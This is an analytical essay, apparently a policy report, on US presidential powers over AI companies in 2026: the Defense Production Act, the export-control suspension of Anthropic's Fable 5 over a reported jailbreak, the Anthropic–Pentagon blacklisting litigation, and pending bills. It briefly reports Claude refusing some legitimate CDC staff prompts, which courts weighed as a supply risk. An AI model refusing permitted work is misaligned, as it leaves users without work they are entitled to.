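Some policy analysts expect "soft nationalisation", in which the government gradually gains influence over AI companies but leaves the shares in private hands. The government might first impose reporting duties and resident inspectors, then approve customers, and eventually appoint directors, as it did at the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008. These analysts argue that a full takeover would be slow, expensive and open to legal challenge, and that officials can get most of what they want without one.

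Events in 2026 fit this forecast better than they fit the plans for public ownership. The order against foreign users came in June, and the same month Trump signed another asking firms to submit advanced models for review 30 days before release. But the review was voluntary, and the term "soft nationalisation" is useless if it covers every kind of regulation. A better test is whether officials can choose a company's managers or decide what it builds. By that test, Anthropic was still a private company when it listed. Its founders and its trust chose the directors, and its usage policy still barred mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the uses that had led to its break with the Pentagon.

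## The legal powers a president can use against an AI company

A president who wants something from an AI company the government does not own has to ask, bargain, or find a law that lets him order it. By December 2026 Congress had passed no law on who may build or release a frontier model. Officials who wanted to give orders therefore relied on statutes that Congress had written for steel mills, foreign sanctions, sensitive exports and patents.

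### The steel seizure of 1952

In April 1952, during the Korean War, Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills so that a strike would not stop production. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the power to give such an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither.

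Lawyers now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in Youngstown, the 1952 steel seizure case, than on the majority opinion. Jackson thought a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, weaker when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against its wishes. An order to take over OpenAI or Anthropic with no statute behind it would at best fall into the middle category. Opponents could argue that it belonged in the weakest because Congress had refused the power. The Defense Production Act of 1950 originally let presidents requisition property, but Congress allowed that part to expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Truman could have tried to use it on the steel mills in 1952, but his lawyers told the Supreme Court that the procedure was too cumbersome.

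*Youngstown* can protect a company from a presidential order only after a court rules, which can take weeks. The trial judge ruled against Truman three weeks after he seized the steel mills, and the Supreme Court ruled eight weeks after the seizure. In June 2026 a government order kept a frontier model off the market for 18 days, and officials withdrew the order before any court had ruled on it.

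The table gives the most likely effect of each law that a president might borrow. Courts have settled very little of this for AI.

| Power | What triggers it | Hand over weights? | Retrain a model? | Delay a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, orders to firms | The president judges that national defence needs it | Doubtful | Doubtful | Possible in theory |
| Defense Production Act, information demands | An inquiry related to national defence | Doubtful | No | No |
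| Emergency economic powers | A declared emergency over a foreign threat | No | No | Only for foreign users |
| Exclusion from contracts | A finding that a supplier is a security risk | No | No | No |
| Export licensing | A national security concern about an export | No | Only as the price of a licence | Yes |
| Secrecy order | A patent application | No | No | Rarely |

### The Defense Production Act

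Hegseth raised the Defense Production Act when he met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes two powers in Title I, the part of the Act that Hegseth probably had in mind. One is the priority order, which requires a firm to serve the government before other customers. Agencies use such orders routinely, including for software. Under a priority order, Anthropic would have to sell the Pentagon the same Claude that other customers get, but sooner.

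The other power is much broader. A president can require a firm to accept a contract, and can allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. Officials rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, who found that presidents have barely used the allocation power since.

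Before a president uses Title I of the Defense Production Act to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to defence, and that the government could not otherwise get enough without seriously disrupting that market. The statute attaches these conditions only to controls on the civilian market, although the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes them as conditions on all of Title I. They would matter if a president tried to keep a new model from the public, because the model is not scarce. A company can run as many copies of it as its scarce supply of chips allows.

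The legal strength of Hegseth's threat depended on what he wanted. He most likely wanted Claude without the contract terms that barred autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The government could argue this was the same product on different terms, and the law lets a president set conditions when he allocates services. Anthropic could answer that it sold no such version to anyone. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a company may normally refuse an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who rejects its regular terms of sale, unless Commerce directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power slightly favors the government in this dispute.

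An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product. Baker thinks Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to force firms to make things they do not ordinarily make. Under the major questions doctrine, courts are also reluctant to find vast powers in vague statutes.

Free speech is another obstacle to forced retraining. If deciding what a model will and won't do is an editorial choice, the government would be compelling Anthropic to express values it rejects. The Supreme Court accepted in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that protection extends. The argument is much weaker against a priority order, which doesn't change the model.

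The weights would be at least as hard to obtain as a retrained model. Anthropic sells the use of its models and keeps the files, so an order for the weights would be for something it does not supply. Such an order would also come close to the requisition power that Congress let lapse. Title VII of the Act gives the president a narrower power to demand information. In a 2023 order, Joe Biden used it to make developers report their training runs, their safety tests, who held the weights and how they were protected, but he did not demand a copy of the weights. Republicans called even that overreach, and Trump later rescinded the order.

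A firm that wilfully disobeys a Title I order risks criminal penalties. Rozenshtein therefore expects that Anthropic would have complied under protest and gone straight to court for a restraining order. Hegseth never tested this, and when his deadline passed he declared the company a supply-chain risk instead. The threat may still have been useful to him. Baker observes that officials can often get what they want just by having a power available.

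It also did political damage. Two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, warned that using the Act against American companies would destroy its bipartisan support, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). In April the House Financial Services Committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would allow Title I orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The bill would limit the president less than it appears to, because he declares national emergencies himself.

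Presidents also depend on Congress to renew the Act. Most of it lapsed for several weeks in October and November 2025. On 22 October Trump invoked its financial provisions for oil production, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*, so his administration evidently considered those provisions still in force. The Act's next expiry date was 30 September 2026.

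### Emergency economic powers, exclusion and secrecy orders

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who declares an emergency over a threat from abroad can block transactions and property in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury uses it to run most American sanctions. A president could try to use it to cut off an AI company's foreign customers, and the sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. It would not let him order the company to hand over weights or retrain a model.

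Congress barred presidents from using the Act against "informational materials", which arguably include a chatbot's answers. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act's power to "regulate" imports does not authorise tariffs. Rozenshtein cites the ruling as a warning to officials who want to stretch old statutes. A ban on serving foreigners would be closer to the text than a tariff, because the Act lets presidents prohibit transactions. Congress can end an emergency by joint resolution, but the president can veto it.

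Procurement law lets agencies refuse to buy from a supplier they judge a security risk. An exclusion costs the firm sales and may frighten off contractors who want to keep their government work, but the firm still controls its weights, training methods and release dates. It can also challenge the finding in court, as Anthropic has. Rozenshtein points out that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, because he called Anthropic a danger to the Pentagon's supply chain while claiming to need its product badly enough to compel a sale.

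The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is the closest thing in patent law to the secrecy rules for the bomb. If a defence official reviewing a patent application decides that publication would harm national security, the patent office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts a year, and officials can renew it. The inventor can appeal to the commerce secretary and claim compensation. But the power depends on a patent application, and a company can keep its weights and training methods as trade secrets instead.

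### Why Fable 5 went offline for 18 days

Export licensing is the only one of these powers that has taken a frontier model off the market. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department decides which goods, software and technology need a licence to leave the country. It can also tell a single company by confidential letter that a particular export now needs a licence. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires. Commerce has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Congress exempted decisions under the Act from the usual law for challenging agencies in court, so a company's main remaining arguments are that Commerce exceeded its authority or violated the Constitution.

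At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the government ordering it to cut off every foreign national from two models, including foreigners in the United States and on its own staff, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 was its most capable model, and Fable 5 was a version with extra safeguards for public use. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The Commerce Department's order therefore led to the suspension, although it did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans.

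The government imposed the export controls because of a reported "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced*, reports that Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing, told the government it had found one in Fable 5. David Sacks said the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work. He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that they turned to export controls only when it refused.

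Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. According to the company, the flaws found this way were minor and already known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that no developer could release a new model if the government applied the same standard to everyone.

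The public evidence does not show who was right about the danger. The government published neither its evidence nor the letter, which Bloomberg obtained four days later. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and that Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, which both lend some support to the suspicion of a grudge. But Gold reports that Anthropic worked with the government on undisclosed risks before Mythos 5 could return, so officials had probably found something they wanted fixed.

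Commerce first relaxed the order for Mythos 5. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports that by 26 June organisations on an approved list could use the model again, as could their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to customers the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

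### Was it lawful?

The legal basis for Commerce's letter was weak. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a set of countries that includes Russia and China, yet applied its restriction to all foreign nationals. It also cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. A more basic problem is whether answering a foreigner's question exports anything. The regulations treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable 5 user never sees the weights or the source code, and Commerce has long classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

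Commerce could reply that a rival might copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Commerce's own rules on ordinary software weaken that argument. A programmer can, with difficulty, work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet Commerce does not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

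Rozenshtein's better theory for the government is that some answers, such as working instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technology. That would justify banning those answers, but it would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters had failed. He also notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export law to foreigners' remote use of American technology, which suggests that current law doesn't cover such use.

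Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, presents the government's case as an export lawyer would. On that view, officials who believe foreigners can unlock a dangerous capability should stop access first and debate the technical merits later. This caution makes sense for a few days, but the argument sets no limit on how long officials can put off that debate. Legion Legaltech, a customer, sued on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left a judge with little to decide.

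Export licensing is still the power AI companies have most reason to fear. Commerce could not have used it to take Anthropic's weights and did not order any retraining, but a company losing sales every day has a strong incentive to make whatever changes officials request.

### The thirty-day request

Ten days before the letter, Trump had promised a light touch. His executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary scheme within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government would help to choose.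 The public might have to wait longer than those partners.

Trump had postponed a nearly identical order in late May. That draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

In *The Fable Fiasco*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the letter to Anthropic imposed the mandatory approval that Trump had explicitly barred. The criticism is fair as a matter of policy, but it overstates what he promised. He wrote only that nothing in "this section" of the order authorised a licensing requirement. He also preserved agencies' existing legal powers and denied companies any right to enforce the order in court. Commerce could therefore act under the 2018 statute without violating the order.

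The White House soon showed that it could delay a release without any statute. It asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed and put off the full launch, but said such a process should not become the long-term default. Altman said he did not mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. A competitor had just lost its two best products overnight, which must have made the request harder for OpenAI to refuse. A company that agrees to a request also has no order to challenge in court.

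### A law written for the bomb

In 1946 Congress passed a new law for nuclear weapons, the Atomic Energy Act, which made plutonium government property even when a private laboratory held it. No comparable law covers model weights. The Commerce Department can stop foreigners from using a model, and the Pentagon may be able to get priority access to it, but neither can forbid an American company to train the next one.

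A specific statute is also easier to defend against free-speech objections. In 1979 the government used the atomic energy laws to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge granted an injunction, although American courts almost never allow the government to block publication in advance. The government dropped the case only after a newspaper printed similar information. Officials who ordered an AI company to suppress or retrain a model today would have to rely on a much vaguer law.

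The borrowed laws cover much less of the technology than the nuclear laws did, but they also restrain the president far less. In 1946 Congress protected the atomic energy commissioners from dismissal and gave one of its joint committees a right to full information. In June 2026 a cabinet secretary whom the president could dismiss at any time sent a confidential letter shutting off a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and no published standard governed the decision.

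### Bills that would turn the request into a duty

On 10 November Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would let the government delay the release of an AI model. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release, along with information about their training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could take 30 more. A developer would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead with the release, an option Anthropic did not have in June.

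Other proposals differ mainly in who could stop a model. A bill that Representative Ted Lieu sponsored in July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

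The bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes furthest. It would permanently ban superintelligence and require government permission to develop or distribute the most advanced models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Violators could face 20 years in prison. It is also the closest of these bills to the Atomic Energy Act, but it would put a new cabinet department in charge, and a president has much more control over a cabinet secretary than Truman had over the atomic energy commissioners.

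Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises a bill that Anthropic drafted. The government could block a model only if officials could foresee it soon causing over $1 billion of damage, or killing or badly hurting more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department alone could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. Anthropic has an obvious interest in those limits after what happened in June. The government could still act under them, since judges can grant temporary orders within days, and the evidence would go before someone who does not work for the president.

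None of these proposals had become law by the start of December. Democrats won both houses in the November elections, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to start again. The annual defence bill is the most likely way to pass anything sooner, because Congress has enacted one every year for 65 years and AI is among the subjects still under negotiation. After January, supporters will need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses.

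## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Congress had written no law for frontier models, so the most direct clash so far between a president and an AI company went to court under ordinary rules on procurement and free speech. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for two purposes. President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth responded by trying to cut the company off from every federal agency and military contractor. The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. She ruled against the government, but neither side disputed most of the facts she relied on.

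### Two uses that Anthropic would not allow

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had a dedicated version, Claude Gov. Anthropic gave military users much more freedom than ordinary customers, and by January 2026 they could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence. The company still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without a human decision. These bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude and had no technical way to stop a forbidden use.

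The Pentagon accepted both bans for about two years. During that time its security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

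Amodei gave a different reason for each ban in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks for the Pentagon. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not protect Americans much. Ben Thompson has the same worry. Amodei defended the ban on autonomous warfare because Anthropic's testing had convinced the company that Claude was not reliable enough for decisions in which a mistake could be so grave. That objection could fade as models improve, but the one about surveillance would last until Congress changed the law.

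The Pentagon's case was mainly about who decides. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to either ban. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but no commander would want to call a supplier for permission during an attack. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, filed a brief on the government's side. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty in operations if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

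The Pentagon also denied wanting to do either thing Anthropic had banned. In February its spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want weapons that operate "without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If he was right, the bans would have barely restricted the military. But Anthropic had no way to check how officials would interpret the law, and under an "all lawful uses" clause their interpretation would have determined which uses were allowed.

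Neither side thought the Pentagon had to buy Claude. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier, and Hegseth told him on 24 February that many others had never raised such concerns. The dispute could have ended with a cancelled contract.

### From a contract to a blacklist

At that meeting Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's worries "understandable". He gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. On 26 February Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

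Trump acted more than an hour before the deadline. On Truth Social, he called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain-risk designation on X and declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, that would have forced Amazon, which sells cloud services to the Pentagon and supplies Anthropic with computing, to choose between the two.

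Agencies treated the president's post as a formal order. The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use a Claude model on 28 February, and the Securities and Exchange Commission told staff to make sure nobody could access it. Congress set up both commissions to be partly independent of the president. Government lawyers later admitted that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from dealing with Anthropic, but by August he had still not withdrawn his order.

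The formal designation came on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. The Pentagon then cancelled its contracts with the company, began removing Claude and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case entry, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In a four-page memo setting out the reasons, Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and said that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude in a real operation. An Anthropic executive had asked a software contractor about that use, but Amodei had told the department before the ban that the company did not object to it.

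Michael's conduct makes the memo hard to take at face value. On the morning of 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, he sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote "I think we are very close here". In April the National Security Agency reportedly began using Mythos, an Anthropic model especially good at finding software flaws. The military also used Claude to support its operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Hegseth had allowed six months for the switch, so some continued use was planned, but officials who feared sabotage would be unlikely to have kept using the software in a war.

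### Why two courts reached opposite results

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, one from 2010 and the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, from 2018. Challenges under the 2018 law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| | 2010 law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
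| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions, other subversion | Sabotage, unwanted functions, data extraction, other manipulation |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| First ruling | Blocked the measures, 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation, 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by 2 votes to 1, 25 September |
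| Hegseth's motive | To punish public criticism | To respond to the refusal of a contract term |
| Failure to give notice first | Violated the Constitution | Harmless |

Lin's injunction in March left the Pentagon free to use other suppliers. The D.C. Circuit was more cautious in April and declined to stay the designation. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing how the military gets AI during a war. In the order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the judges also called Anthropic's refusal the "impetus" for the designation, which was close to the majority's explanation in September.

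By the time Lin gave her final ruling, the government had abandoned most of its security case. Anthropic had shown that a model does not change once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the company cannot alter it or shut it down. An update requires training a new model, which the Pentagon tests before using. Government lawyers stopped claiming otherwise and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Their remaining argument was that Anthropic might hide something in a future version. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* reports that at a hearing on 30 July they argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot assess them like hardware. That is a fair description of AI models, but it applies to OpenAI's as much as to Anthropic's.

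Lin then asked why Hegseth had singled out Anthropic. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving it would have done the same without the speech. Lin pointed to the insults in the two posts, Michael's complaints about the press, and the timing, since the ban came one day after Amodei's public refusal. She also found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the record before the quarrel became public. She concluded that officials wanted to make an example of the company.

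One of Lin's inferences is weaker. The government had argued that Anthropic could secretly change a model whatever contract it signed, and she read this as an admission that signing would not have prevented the ban. But Hegseth's ultimatum implied that signing would have prevented it, and the risk of secret changes could remain under a contract without being the reason for the ban. Her other evidence is strong enough without this inference.

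The US District Court for the Northern District of California also held that the government should have told Anthropic its reasons and let it reply before acting. Judge Lin read the 2010 law as covering hidden sabotage, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. She ruled for the government on Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Her decision stops a president from using procurement to punish a critic but leaves his authority over what agencies buy largely intact.

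Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion in September. The majority did not look for hostility because the 2018 law covers the risk from "any person". According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, it held that the way Anthropic trained Claude could restrict military operations even if the company never changed the model again. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the judges counted the company's theoretical ability to supply updates and some past refusals by Claude. Anthropic had since fixed the refusals. In the example the government cited most in California, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

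The majority has a point. A company trains its model to refuse some requests, and those refusals stay in the model wherever it runs, so a buyer who cannot inspect the training has reason to care about the seller's values. But this is true of every AI supplier. Anthropic's lawyers, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, say the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Nearly every software company arranges and controls what its product will do. If they all meet the definition, the defense secretary can choose which of them to exclude.

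The different wording of the two laws explains why Hegseth needed evidence of an adversary under one and not the other, but not why two courts with essentially the same facts disagreed about his motive and about whether the missing notice mattered. The majority called the omission harmless because hearing from Anthropic would not have changed Hegseth's decision. That may well be true, but the reasoning helps an official who has made up his mind in advance.

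The D.C. majority also deferred far more to the Pentagon. Katsas wrote that balancing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility. Trump appointed both Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao, who made up the majority, and both worked in his first administration, according to Ars Technica's *Trump-appointed judges refuse to block Trump blacklisting of Anthropic AI tech* (2026). Lin is a Biden appointee.

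Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, the panel's third member and also a Republican appointee, dissented. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says she argued that Anthropic "did fall within" the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. This is almost certainly a slip for "did not", because the view as printed would have given her a reason to join the majority, and Anthropic cites her dissent in its own support. The company had argued that the 2018 law requires a finding of malice, which Hegseth never made.

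### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its lawyers argue that the majority gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, a phrase quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). They also say Congress aimed the law at hostile foreign actors, the missing notice should have mattered, and the judges ignored clear evidence of retaliation.

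Anthropic has had wide support in the case. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a week after the petition, the former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians urged the court to take the case. Alan Rozenshtein, Dean Ball and Dwarkesh Patel signed briefs supporting the company earlier in the year, so they have taken part in the case as well as written about the dispute.

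The government opposed the rehearing request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Lawyers who advise contractors disagree. They warn in National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* that officials may now be able to use a law meant for hostile suppliers against any American firm whose restrictions hinder the government.

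The petition was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because the D.C. Circuit has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are few for a forecast, but the direct conflict with Lin's findings gives the judges another reason to take the case.

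### What Anthropic lost and who replaced it

The surviving ban is much narrower than the one Trump and Hegseth announced. Lin's permanent injunction blocks the order to all federal agencies, the boycott by contractors and the designation under the 2010 law. Under the 2018 law, the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its own contracts. A contractor has to remove it only when a Pentagon contracting officer tells it to in writing, and can keep using it for unrelated business, as Mondaq explains. But contractors also have to make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether their defence work, including work by their suppliers, involves Claude, and some will probably find it simpler to stop using it altogether.

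Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers linked to the Pentagon. More than 100 business customers contacted the company, worried about the ban. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency, to a competing model. Anthropic still estimates its losses in the billions, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. No court has confirmed that estimate.

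Anthropic's other business still grew quickly, and the government cited this as evidence that the label had done no harm. Lin gave the argument little weight because her injunction had by then stopped most of the measures. The growth does not show what a full boycott would have done.

Officials are still attacking the company. On 20 November, the day after its shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk and that an appeals court had confirmed it. He said the company forbade using Claude to manage battles or develop weapons, a much broader restriction than the two bans in the court record. He also said the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities". The shares had closed at $97.17 on their first day and were trading at about $87 before the market opened on 20 November, but they were already falling when he spoke, so his remarks cannot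 explain the whole drop. Even Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, complained about the timing, according to Freedom Bunker.

OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the February ban. Under Hegseth's January order, the Pentagon's starting point for any replacement was the clause Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI and the Pentagon reportedly also agreed on a "safety layer". In a memo to staff that day, which later leaked, Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater" and accused both sides of telling "straight up lies" about it. His account needs some caution because OpenAI was a rival that had just taken his customer.

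In March a group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. In California, 38 people from major AI companies told Lin that the ban would "chill" professional debate among those who best understand how AI could lead to "catastrophic misuse". Their briefs may have helped persuade her that the harm went beyond one company, since she cited them on that point, but they did not stop the Pentagon from finding another supplier.

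Hegseth could risk punishing Anthropic because he could replace it. He said the Pentagon's other suppliers had no objection to his terms. The government owned the atomic plants, but Anthropic owned Claude, so the military had to get similar abilities elsewhere. If all four companies with Pentagon AI awards had refused the two uses Anthropic did, Hegseth would have had to accept their limits, find a law that could compel them, or do without the best American models.

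## AI companies as partners of the White House

The large developers other than Anthropic went on supplying the Pentagon, so Hegseth never faced a joint refusal. Even Anthropic cooperated with the government outside the disputed contract. While suing the administration in 2026, it let federal officials test its unreleased models and signed a safety agreement with Trump.

Cooperation with AI companies can give a president things he has no clear power to demand. No federal statute requires a company to show officials a model before release, but a company can agree to do so without a vote in Congress or a favourable court ruling. The president also has a good deal to offer in return, since the government buys AI, decides how strictly to regulate it, and can take a company's side against the states.

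### What each side gets

In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examine their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in 2024 and renegotiated them to fit Trump's AI policy. *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware) reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 assessments. *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* (NewsGhana) reports that developers often hand over a version with its safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can look for national security risks. The executive therefore learns what a new model can do before the public does, and probably before Congress.

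The White House strongly influences who runs these tests, because Congress has never given CAISI a permanent legal basis. Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, lost his job as CAISI director after four days. White House officials had reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up his shares in the company to take the post.

The NSA's separate tests of hacking ability, which Trump ordered in June, are also voluntary. The order still creates classified benchmarks and a government-run review period, as the law firm Ropes & Gray notes in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). A later administration could keep both and ask Congress to make them compulsory. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that officials finalised the rules in August but did not publish them, so the public could not judge what companies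 were agreeing to.

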